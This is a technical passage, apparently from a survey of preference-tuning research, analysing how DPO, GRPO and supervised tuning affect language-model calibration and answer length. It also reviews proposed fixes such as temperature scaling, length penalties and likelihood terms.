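### Three kinds of confidence

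For multiple-choice questions, researchers usually calculate a model's confidence in an answer option by dividing that option's probability by the total probability of all the options. If A has a probability of 0.30 as the next token and B, C and D have 0.05 each, the model's confidence in A is 0.30/0.45, or 0.67. The remaining 0.55 is spread over other tokens that could start a reply, such as "The".

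*Know When You're Wrong* measures the effect of this division using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the division raised Gemma-3-4B's AUROC from 0.46 to 0.79 but barely changed GLM-4-9B's. Chat models probably differ in how readily they begin with a bare answer, so a raw probability partly measures their style of reply.

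Open-ended questions have no list of answer options, so researchers can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The result depends on the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own output than when the user supplies it.

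A model can also state its confidence in words, for example as a score out of ten. This is the only one of the three measures that users normally see. Stated confidence can be badly calibrated even when the option probabilities are well calibrated, and vice versa.

### What a low calibration error can hide

ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A model that guesses among four options with 25% confidence has an ECE of zero, like the unskilled forecaster who gave a 0.3 chance of rain every time. When Xiao and colleagues trained a Llama model solely to reduce calibration error, its ECE fell to 0.0002 and its accuracy fell to 24.8%, about the level of guessing.

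The table compares this guesser with two better-informed models. Each gives its favourite option a fixed probability and splits the rest equally.

| Confidence in the favourite option | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score over all four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.750 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.587 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.493 |

The third model is overconfident, but it has the best Brier score because it picks the correct option more often. This ranking requires the Brier score to cover all four options. If we score only the forecast that the favourite option is correct, the guesser comes first with 0.19, ahead of the other two models' 0.24 and 0.22, because it is usually wrong and its low confidence reflects that.

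ECE can also fall without any change in confidence. If a model is 100% confident in every answer, its ECE equals its error rate, so training it to answer more questions correctly lowers its ECE even though it is still 100% confident in its wrong answers.

### From the base model to the chat model

Some of the largest changes in calibration are between a pretrained model and its developer's finished chat version. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) reports that ECE on MMLU-Pro rose from 0.02 to 0.53 for Gemma-3-12B and from 0.06 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B, while accuracy changed by less than three percentage points for both models. On GPQA, another set of difficult questions, average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90%.

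These comparisons cover everything the developers did after pretraining, so they do not show which step made calibration worse. Hu and colleagues showed that much of the extra confidence was unnecessary by mixing the weights of the pretrained and chat models, which requires no further training. On GPQA, a mixture with 70% of the weight on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 33.0% of questions correctly, compared with 31.5% for the pretrained model and 29.1% for the chat model. Its ECE was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the chat model. However, mixtures with more of the pretrained weights follow instructions less well and write more toxic text.

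Supervised tuning can cause overconfidence without any preference loss. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tuned three pretrained models on example conversations, then tested them on multiple-choice questions in 42 languages. The table shows their ECE on those questions.

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on OpenHermes | Tuned on Tulu3Mixture |
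|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |

The same model's calibration depended strongly on which conversations it was tuned on. It also depended on the benchmark. On a second benchmark, Mistral's ECE fell from 0.150 to about 0.13. In Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same.

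The log loss in supervised tuning is strictly proper only for the distribution of the tuning conversations, so it doesn't guarantee calibration on other data, such as exam questions in Yoruba. Huang and colleagues got better calibration with label smoothing, which replaces a small share s of each training label with a uniform distribution over all K possible labels. When the true probability is p, the smoothed loss is lowest at (1 − s)p + s/K. With s = 0.1 and a large vocabulary, the best report for a true probability of 0.8 is about 0.72. The smoothed loss is therefore improper for the training distribution, where it rewards underconfidence, but it cut Gemma's ECE on different data after tuning on OpenHermes from 0.317 to 0.044.

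The clearest evidence that preference tuning harms calibration comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who compared Mistral-7B with two tuned versions of it, one with supervised tuning only and one with supervised tuning followed by DPO. They measured confidence in the meaning of an answer rather than its exact wording. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Including the supervised version separates the effect of DPO from that of the earlier tuning, which comparing only pretrained and chat models cannot do.

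Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the result to DPO not training with a proper loss. DPO's loss is proper for preferences between pairs of answers, but not for the distribution over answers, and amplification by 1/β can make a policy overconfident even when it predicts raters' choices perfectly. The DPO stage also used different data from the supervised stage, so the result can be attributed to the stage as a whole, but not specifically to the loss or to the preferences it was fitted to.

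### Repairing aligned models

Xiao and colleagues, in a follow-up to their work on preference collapse, tested four chat models on general, medical and elementary science questions. They suggest that preference collapse spreads to multiple-choice questions, so that a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer letter whether or not it is correct. They then tried two fixes.

Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of each option's probability by a number T, the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.77, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Calibration-aware fine-tuning trains the model further, on 3,000 questions with known answers. The table shows ECE on held-out questions of the same kinds.

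| Model | Before repair | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3%, 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4%, 44.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1%, 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3%, 65.1% |

The ECEs before repair are not typical of aligned models, because Xiao and colleagues chose these four models for their notably poor calibration. They set aside the official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent. Vicuna is a doubtful example of preference training. Xiao and colleagues label it an RLHF model, but in their appendix they describe it as fine-tuned on about 125,000 conversations shared by users. Its ECE of 0.142 may therefore be another case of miscalibration after supervised tuning.

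Temperature scaling is a natural way to correct amplification by 1/β. If the reference model gave all options equal probability, setting T to 1/β would turn DPO's policy odds back into the raters' preference odds, though not into odds of being correct. The ECE of 0.06 to 0.11 that remained after temperature scaling suggests that uniform sharpening of every distribution does not fully explain the models' errors.

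Temperature scaling normally requires questions with known answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) avoids this by calibrating a tuned model against a pretrained one. Calibrated against the pretrained Gemma-3-12B, DeepSeek-V3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.067 on medical questions.

The version of calibration-aware fine-tuning in the table is supervised training on the letter of the correct answer. Adding an explicit penalty on calibration error made little difference. The log loss therefore corrected the probabilities that ECE measures once the training data contained the right target. The recalibrated models won between 46% and 62% of comparisons against the originals, as judged by GPT-4, so overconfidence about exam answers was evidently not necessary for writing answers that GPT-4 rated well.

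A second version, which also trains on the text of the questions, raised accuracy to between 60% and 85%, with an ECE of 0.05 to 0.10. Xiao and colleagues argue that this version needs the penalty because a model above a certain accuracy cannot have an ECE of zero. This cannot be true of every model, since one that is right 85% of the time could report 85% confidence in every answer, and the ECE of its chosen answers would be zero.

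Their own results also give the penalty little support. Compared with no penalty, the recommended strength lowered Vicuna's ECE from 0.122 to 0.047 but changed ECE by less than 0.002 for the other three models. It reduced accuracy for all four models, by between about 3 percentage points for Olmo and 23 for Vicuna.

The ranking of the repairs can depend on how many confidence groups are used to compute ECE. On a separate set of science questions, Olmo's ECE with ten groups was 0.116 after temperature scaling and 0.023 after calibration-aware fine-tuning. With fourteen groups, the order reversed, at 0.027 and 0.057. Fine-tuning still had the lower ECE in five of the eight comparisons with fourteen groups.

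### Three training methods on the same tasks

*Know When You're Wrong* compares training methods more directly. The researchers started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it on seven tasks in three ways: supervised learning, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They measured confidence by option probabilities on four tasks and by the model's judgement of its own answer on the other three.

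| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

ECE improved under both GRPO and DPO, although the paper's abstract says they degraded the reliability of confidence. AUROC got worse under DPO but hardly changed under GRPO. ECE fell mostly because accuracy rose. When the researchers sorted the yes-or-no reading questions into ten groups by confidence, the average confidence in nine of the groups was 1.000, both before training and after DPO. On the four tasks with answer options, DPO's average ECE of 0.120 was close to its average error rate of 0.125.

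The experiment therefore shows that DPO failed to correct an overconfident model, but it cannot test whether DPO makes a calibrated model overconfident, because confidence on these tasks was already near its maximum.

The model was also underconfident about some answers after DPO. When it judged its own answers to trivia questions, its confidence was close to 0 in the lowest four of the ten groups, although 14% to 27% of those answers were correct. In the top five groups, its confidence was close to 1, but only 62% to 90% of the answers were correct.

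The choice of training pairs may explain some of the fall in AUROC. AUROC fell most on GSM8K's maths problems, from 0.773 to 0.629, and the pairs there matched a correct solution with an empty reply. A model can learn to prefer any solution to an empty reply without learning which solutions are wrong. Empty replies don't fully explain the fall, because the trivia questions used them too, and AUROC there rose slightly when the model answered without supporting documents.

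The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of properness. If "Yes" is correct for 80% of a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart, the supervised loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8. With the β of 0.05 used in this experiment, DPO's loss is lowest when the odds of "Yes" are about a trillion times those of the reference model. The ECE test uses only the model's probabilities, which supervised training fits directly to how often each answer is correct. Supervised training also used twice the learning rate and processed twice as many examples.

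Testing the effect of properness would require training the same model on the same pairs twice, once with a loss that elicits preference probabilities, such as the logistic loss, and once with a loss that does not, such as the hinge loss. The margins from both runs would then need to be converted to probabilities through a suitable link. None of these studies makes that comparison.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

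Calibration before training also matters in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026). Three Qwen3 models were already overconfident on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, with ECEs between 0.17 and 0.30. Supervised training on 500 correct answers reduced these to between 0.06 and 0.09. GRPO raised accuracy more but left the ECEs between 0.15 and 0.24. The supervised models also stayed better calibrated than the GRPO models on a second question set that neither had trained on.

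The GRPO models reasoned in writing before they answered, while the supervised models answered straight away. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the final token after a chain of reasoning only extracts a decision already made in the reasoning. A model whose reasoning leads to B in six attempts out of ten and to A in the other four may still give the final letter a probability of nearly 1 every time. The high confidence then comes partly from measuring it at the final token. GRPO's reward in this study was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so neither a preference loss nor raters' tastes can explain the result.

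In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems in three ways: supervised learning on a larger model's correct solutions, reinforcement learning, and on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the larger model's token probabilities. They measured confidence at several stages of reasoning by how strongly the next-token distribution favoured a few tokens. They then tested whether this measure separated right answers from wrong ones, which is a test of ranking rather than calibration.

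The reinforcement learning model's confidence was the least informative of the three before reasoning and the most informative afterwards. Before reasoning, its AUROC for predicting which problems it would solve was 0.32, so it tended to be more confident on the problems it failed. The distilled model had the highest AUROC, 0.64. Li and colleagues then measured confidence after reasoning, kept the 10% of solutions with the highest confidence, and took a majority vote among them. The reinforcement learning model's accuracy was 62.8% with this filter, compared with 57.4% when all solutions voted. The same filter lowered the other two models' accuracy by about five percentage points.

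Supervised training gave the best confidence signal during reasoning. Stopping the supervised model's least confident solutions early raised accuracy on one mathematics contest from 18.8% to 26.9% while using 30% of the tokens. The study did not include DPO, but it shows that measuring confidence only at the end can give the wrong impression of how a training method affects it.

### Confidence stated in words

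Raters judge a model's wording without seeing its token probabilities. If they favour confident answers, a reward model can learn to reward confidence itself. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested for this by adding a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of an answer and a low score (0 to 3) to another. A separate reward model and a DPO model used as a reward model both consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when raters had rejected the answer.

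In line with this bias, models trained with PPO or DPO stated high confidence more often than the models they started from. But their calibration got worse in only some comparisons. After PPO, Llama 3 8B's ECE was lower on four of six datasets when it answered directly and on five of six when it reasoned first. For a Mistral model trained with DPO, ECE rose in six of twelve comparisons and fell in the other six. Higher accuracy explains some of the decreases in ECE.

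A variation on the PPO experiment gives better evidence that the reward model matters. Ordinary PPO training did not ask the model for its confidence, so the reward model's bias could have little effect. When Leng and colleagues added requests for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, Llama's ECE with direct answers was higher than under ordinary PPO on five of the six datasets. On professional knowledge questions, it was 0.495 instead of 0.408. They then kept those prompts but retrained the reward model to reward high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. ECE fell on all six datasets, to 0.385 on the professional knowledge questions. Both runs used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, so the difference comes from the change in the reward model.

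Their other remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5),

where r̂ is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, Δ is a running average of such rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer one point above average gains 0.8 if the model states a confidence of 0.9, and an answer one point below average loses 0.8. This formula is a straight line in s, so it has the same fault as the linear score for rain forecasts. The best report is 1 if the model expects an above-average reward and 0 if it does not.

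The adjusted reward nevertheless reduced Llama's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.173 under ordinary PPO to 0.046. AUROC stayed at 0.58, which suggests that the model lowered its stated confidence in general without getting better at recognising its mistakes.

Leng and colleagues also applied the idea to DPO. They added comparisons that favour high confidence over low when the answer is the chosen one, and low over high when it is the rejected one. With direct answers, the Mistral model's ECE fell from 0.177 to 0.051 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.291 to 0.104 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. On an easier set of science questions, it rose slightly, from 0.085 to 0.097.

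Some of the gain came from further training on new data. Ordinary DPO on the same answers, without the confidence scores, lowered ECE on CommonsenseQA to 0.116. The added comparisons use the same logistic loss as DPO, so that loss can raise or lower stated confidence, depending on which answers are preferred, and does not in itself push it too high.

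## Response length before and after preference tuning

If raters like confident answers, training can make a model sound more confident, and if they like long answers, it can make a model write more. Answers usually do get longer after preference training, and researchers have proposed three explanations:

- Raters and judge models favour longer answers, and training reproduces this preference.
- DPO scores a response by summing over its tokens, so longer responses can get larger scores.
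- Training takes probability away from the labelled responses, and some of it goes to long responses that are not in the data.

All three could be true at once. Even a small change in the model can make answers much longer, because a model ends an answer by producing a special end token. Lowering that token's probability from 1% to 0.5% at every position doubles the average answer from 100 tokens to 200.

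### Whether raters and judges favour length

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) credits Singhal and colleagues (2023) with linking longer answers under RLHF to preference data that favour length. The bias was small in the two datasets Park and colleagues used. Chosen responses in Anthropic-HH averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2.

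The bias was stronger in MultiPref, a dataset of about 31,000 judgements by 227 annotators. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) reports that when one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators preferred the longer one about 73% of the time.

Longer answers may win because they contain more useful information, so these figures do not prove that raters value length itself. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o lengthen answers to 100 questions without changing anything else, then shorten each lengthened answer to form a pair. Four reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs on average, but people preferred it in only 33.7%. Three commercial models used as judges also chose the longer version more often than people did.

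The reward models do not seem to have simply learned their preference for longer answers from human labels. In a sample of their training data, length had about the same correlation with human choices as in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly preferred the shorter answer. After further training on 1,000 pairs in which the lengthened answer was the rejected one, the reward models chose the longer version 15 percentage points less often. Their disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points, which could be noise.

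Not all reward models favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school maths problems. A Llama-based model from AllenAI picked the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was concise but only 56.2% when it was verbose. A DeBERTa model showed the opposite pattern, picking the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose.

### How much longer answers get

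Park and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on their two datasets and sampled 256 answers for each of three values of β. The answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data, and smaller values of β gave longer answers. In one run on Anthropic-HH, most of the increase in length happened within the first tenth of an epoch.

A difference of three or four tokens between chosen and rejected responses could explain a doubling in length, because DPO raises the preference odds to the power 1/β. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the longer answer by (0.55/0.45)^10, or about 7.4. A correct fit to a slight preference can therefore make answers much longer. The effect of β is consistent with this, although a smaller β also lets the policy drift in other ways.

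On MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues found that DPO lengthened the answers of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 289 to 385 tokens and those of Llama-3.1-8B from 310 to 378. The labels favoured Markdown as strongly as length, yet DPO did not clearly increase its use. The smaller model used Markdown in 58% of answers before training and 62% after, a difference within the variation between runs. A preference in the labels therefore does not determine how much the output changes. However, a yes-or-no measure of formatting may miss changes that a token count would show.

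### What the sum over tokens does

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its log-ratio to the reference model is also a sum over tokens. If two responses both have an average log-ratio of 0.02 per token, the total is 2 for a response of 100 tokens and 6 for one of 300. With β = 0.1, the longer response scores 0.4 higher, which a sigmoid converts to a 60% probability of being preferred. If the average is −0.02, the totals are −2 and −6, and the shorter response scores higher.

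At the minimum of DPO's loss, the margin equals the log-odds of η regardless of the responses' lengths, so the sum has no such effect there. The sum can affect length only through the path training takes or how the model generalises to other responses.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO overestimates the reward gap when the chosen response is longer than the rejected one and underestimates it when the chosen response is shorter. Pairs with a longer chosen response would then have a lower loss. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) reports the opposite for 1,000 training pairs, where the loss was high when the chosen response was longer and low when it was shorter.

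Either pattern can occur, depending on whether training has raised or lowered the probabilities of the labelled responses. The table shows DPO's loss with β = 0.1 for responses of 100 and 300 tokens. In both rows, the chosen response's average log-ratio per token exceeds the rejected response's by the same amount.

| Average log-ratio per token (chosen, rejected) | Loss when the chosen response is longer | Loss when the chosen response is shorter |
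|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.01 | 0.474 | 0.744 |
| −0.02, −0.03 | 0.854 | 0.403 |

The losses in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* match the second row, where both responses have lost probability, as they do in likelihood displacement. DPO then gives more weight to pairs with a longer chosen response, because a pair's weight in the gradient grows with its loss. In the first row these pairs get less weight, contrary to Lu and colleagues' claim that overestimated rewards contribute more to the gradient. Any extra tendency towards long answers would have to come from each update raising the probability of more tokens.

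Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue differently in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. They differentiate DPO's loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses and find that each derivative is inversely proportional to that response's probability. Because long responses have tiny probabilities, the paper concludes that training concentrates on making long chosen responses more probable. But a language model's scores act on log-probabilities. Multiplying each derivative by the response's probability gives the derivative with respect to its log-probability, and the two results are always equal in size. The argument therefore does not show that DPO favours length.

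Park and colleagues' evidence for the third explanation also needs careful interpretation. They found that the rewards implied by DPO's policy had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but that length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in these rewards on the policy's own answers. They conclude that DPO exploits length outside its training data.

Part of this correlation is expected because a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. When the policy generates the text, the expected log-ratio of each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative. If it averages 0.02, answers of 100 and 300 tokens have average log-ratios of 2 and 6, even if training never favoured length. Many of the policy's answers were much longer than those in the data, which is more direct evidence that probability moved to unseen responses.

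### Correcting the loss for length

Park and colleagues' remedy is to subtract α|y| from the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens in the response and α sets the size of the penalty. The normalising constant cancels as it does in DPO, and the loss becomes

−ln σ(m + α|y_w| − α|y_l|).

If A is 100 tokens longer than B, η = 0.8 and α = 0.005, the best margin falls from 1.386 to 0.886. With β = 0.1, this reduction of 0.5 divides the policy's odds of A over B by e^5, or about 150. The offset depends on the two responses and not on which one wins, so we can recover η by adding the offset back to the margin before applying the sigmoid.

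With this penalty and a small β, the answers were as short as those from ordinary DPO with β = 0.5, but GPT-4 preferred them more often. Win rates improved by nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. A penalty can also discourage answers that need to be long. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on training a large language model, found that plain DPO outperformed a length-regularised version, particularly in mathematics and coding.

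Two other methods reduce the effect of the longer response's extra tokens. Lu and colleagues' SamPO randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one contains, and sums only their log-ratios. Liu and colleagues' LD-DPO keeps every token but multiplies the log-probabilities of those beyond the shorter response's length by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.5, the log-ratio of the 300-token response in the earlier example falls from 6 to 4. Across three model families, training with LD-DPO produced answers 10% to 40% shorter than training with DPO.

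Ferrara and colleagues instead model the bias in the labels. Their method, BA-DPO, adds a learned constant to the margin when the chosen response is long and subtracts it when the rejected response is long. The constant can account for part of the raters' preference for length, which DPO would have to build into the policy. The table compares the methods on MultiPref. The gap is the accuracy of the policy's implied rewards on held-out pairs with one long response, minus their accuracy on other pairs. A positive gap suggests that the policy has learned the raters' preference for length.

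| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B, average tokens | Gap | Llama-3.1-8B, average tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| Length penalty, α = 0.005 | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| BA-DPO, one shared constant | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

SamPO did not shorten answers in this comparison, although Lu and colleagues reported less verbosity on other data. The length penalty came closest to the reference model's length, but its negative gap suggests that it trained the policy to favour shorter responses. With the penalty's originally published value, α = 0.02, the smaller model's answers fell to 138 tokens and used Markdown more often than under DPO.

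Ferrara and colleagues prove that a bias shared by all raters cannot be separated from quality using votes alone. If we add a constant to the reward of every long response and subtract it from every rater's bias towards length, the predicted choices stay the same. A proper loss can elicit how often raters prefer A to B, but not why they prefer it. Someone has to decide how much of the preference for length to keep, and BA-DPO stays near the reference model's rate of long answers by default.

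### Averaging over tokens

SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them. Averaging gives responses of 100 and 300 tokens the same score if their average log-probabilities per token are equal. RRHF's earlier ranking loss also uses an average, as the survey by Liu and colleagues shows.

In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou and colleagues derive both averaging and the length penalty from one problem. They look for a single probability that best represents the probabilities p₁, …, p_n of a response's n tokens, meaning the value q that minimises

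Σ_k D(q ‖ p_k),

where D is a divergence, a measure of how far apart two values are. Their lemma gives the answer for two choices of D:

- With the KL divergence, q is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so ln q = (1/n) ln π(y|x), which is SimPO's average.
- With the Itakura-Saito divergence, q is the harmonic mean, and ln q = ln π(y|x) + αn for some positive α, which has the form of Park and colleagues' penalty.

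For a response of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125, the product is 0.0625, the geometric mean is 0.25 and the harmonic mean is 0.2. The harmonic mean corresponds to α = 0.58. If both tokens had a probability of 0.25, the product would be the same but α would be 0.69. The lemma's α therefore varies between responses and changes as the policy learns, whereas Park and colleagues use a fixed α. The lemma supports the form of their penalty, but the exact penalty they use does not follow from it.

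### Why averages do not give a distribution over responses

The proof of the lemma shows that each average lies between 0 and 1, but not that the averages sum to 1 over all possible responses. Suppose a model always writes exactly ten tokens, with two equally likely tokens at each position. It has 1,024 possible responses, each with a probability of 1/1,024. The geometric and harmonic means are both 0.5 for every response, so either mean sums to 512 over all responses.

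Dividing the averages by their sum would produce a distribution, but not the one the model samples from. Suppose a one-token response has a probability of 0.1, and each token in a ten-token response has a probability of 0.5. The longer response's average is five times the shorter one's, but the model produces the shorter one about 100 times as often.

Averaging also makes the ordinary log loss improper for whole responses. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 300, and the source of the training text gives each of them half the time. The ordinary log loss is lowest when the model does the same. If we divide each response's loss by its length and write q for the probability of the shorter one, the expected loss is

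−(0.5/100) ln q − (0.5/300) ln(1 − q).

This is lowest at q = 0.75, so the model that minimises it gives the shorter response too often. SimPO's loss on pairs can still elicit η through the right link if the model can set the margins freely, but its averages do not justify claiming that the loss is also proper for the distribution over responses.

### Comparing answers of different lengths

If a judge favours long answers, a model can win more comparisons just by writing more. Park and colleagues cite a study of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates, as judged by GPT-4, correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in the answers. In Ferrara and colleagues' tests on Llama, the reward model used as a judge ranked the training methods in order of answer length.

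Length-controlled win rates are meant to remove this effect. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) explains that they are calculated by fitting a regression to predict the judge's choices, then removing the length term. Suppose the regression gives a model log-odds of 1.0 for winning, of which 0.6 comes from its longer answers. Its ordinary win rate is σ(1.0), or 73%, and its length-controlled rate is σ(0.4), or 60%. This correction brought a benchmark's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers. Another method, AdapAlpaca, matches the lengths of the two answers before the judge compares them.

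The choice of measure can reverse a result, as it did in Guo and colleagues' comparison of DPO with PRO. The regression also cannot separate the effect of wordiness from that of completeness when a longer answer wins, so the correction may remove credit for useful detail.

### How far the evidence separates the explanations

Lu and colleagues used two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback to show that the sum over tokens distorts rewards. The chosen response was always longer than the rejected one in the first set and always shorter in the second. The raters' apparent preference about length therefore also differs between the sets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sum.

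Methods that change the sum but keep the same data have mixed effects on response length. LD-DPO shortened answers and SamPO lengthened them on MultiPref. LD-DPO's result is hard to interpret because discounting the later tokens of a long response weakens both the effect of the sum and whatever the model learns about length from the labels.

BA-DPO gives the best estimate of the labels' contribution. It removed 45% to 51% of the lengthening caused by DPO. For the smaller model, the gap fell almost to zero, but answers were still about 50 tokens longer than the reference model's. The remaining growth could come from the sum, from displaced probability or from detail that improved the answers. Some could also come from a preference for slightly longer answers, because the correction ignores pairs in which neither response is 1.5 times as long as the other.

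Answers grew longer under DPO but not under Guo and colleagues' PRO. This difference is still the most relevant evidence on displaced probability, although KTO also produced longer answers, which suggests that the growth has other causes too.

A cleaner test, which none of these studies includes, would balance the data so that, for every difference in length, the longer response wins as often as it loses. Training on these pairs with summed and averaged scores, each with and without a KL penalty on the policy's own samples, would separate the three explanations better.

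The theory of scoring rules can explain the part of the growth in length that comes from the labels. A proper loss reproduces the raters' preference for length, and a small β amplifies it. On MultiPref, this could account for about half of DPO's lengthening if BA-DPO's correction isolates the bias as intended. The theory also shows that DPO's loss does not prevent probability from moving to long unseen responses, but it does not explain why probability would move to long responses rather than short ones.

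## What happens when the objective is changed

DPO's loss does not fix the absolute probabilities of the labelled responses, which may be why chosen responses lose probability. If so, a loss that fixes those probabilities should reduce the fall. Overconfidence about facts may have a different cause, because neither a preference loss nor a reward for correct answers compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. In that case, a proper score on correctness should improve calibration, but fixing the labelled responses' probabilities may not. Researchers have tried both kinds of change. The anchor in Guo and colleagues' PRO kept the probabilities of chosen responses above their reference values. CHES filtering also reduced displacement, but it changed the data, so its result does not show the effect of changing the loss.

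### Adding the likelihood of the chosen response

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, added the ordinary log loss on the chosen response, divided by its length |y_w|:

L = L_DPO − α ln π(y_w|x) / |y_w|.

In the example with four responses, even a tiny α breaks the tie between DPO's minimisers. When η = 0.8, the added term is the log loss on text that is 80% A and 20% B. With β = 1, the only policy that minimises both terms gives A a probability of 0.8, B 0.2, and C and D zero. The KL penalty in HyPO would instead give C and D 0.116 each. The added term therefore prevents displacement by treating every unlabelled response as bad.

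The term does little to reduce amplification. With β = 0.1 and responses of 200 tokens, α = 1 gives the chosen response's log-probability a weight of only 0.005. The best margin falls from 1.386 to 1.325, and the policy's odds of A over B are still more than half a million to one.

Pang and colleagues tested the loss on GSM8K's school maths problems with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and the researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. The table shows accuracy after one round of training on these solutions.

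| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| Supervised training on the chosen solutions | 65.2% |
| Supervised training on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |

Chosen solutions lost probability under DPO and gained it with the added likelihood term, while the margin grew in both cases. The extra training on correct solutions that this term provides cannot be the whole explanation, because supervised training helped much less on its own and did not help when it came before DPO. Supervised training also made the incorrect solutions more likely, which the combined loss avoided. Three more rounds, each with new solutions from the latest model, raised accuracy to 81.6%.

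Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a theoretical reason for the same kind of term. They look for the policy that does best when the reward function is chosen to fit the comparisons but give that policy a low reward. Under some conditions, this reduces to minimising DPO's loss plus a log loss on responses from a baseline, for which they use the chosen responses. They argue that the added term changes the direction of the update, while β only changes how strongly each pair affects the policy.

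They prove that the resulting policy falls short of any policy that the data cover well by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 22,000 when R = 5, so the bound is too loose to be useful for datasets of ordinary size. It also gives no useful guarantee relative to a better policy that the data do not cover. In Song and colleagues' example, where the best response was unlabelled, a strong likelihood term would limit how much probability the policy could give that response.

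In two seven-billion-parameter models, the term kept chosen responses notably more likely than DPO did. Answers improved only slightly. GPT-4 preferred the new models to the DPO models in 56% and 54% of comparisons, but with only 150 examples for each, both results could be due to chance. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other.

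A fall in likelihood does not always need to be corrected. *AIPO* (2024) reports that a variant of DPO for repeated rounds of training improved performance even though both chosen and rejected responses became less likely. Adding a likelihood term also does not protect all of the model's other abilities. Yuan's training loss included one, and the model still became much worse at categorisation.

### Penalising only a fall

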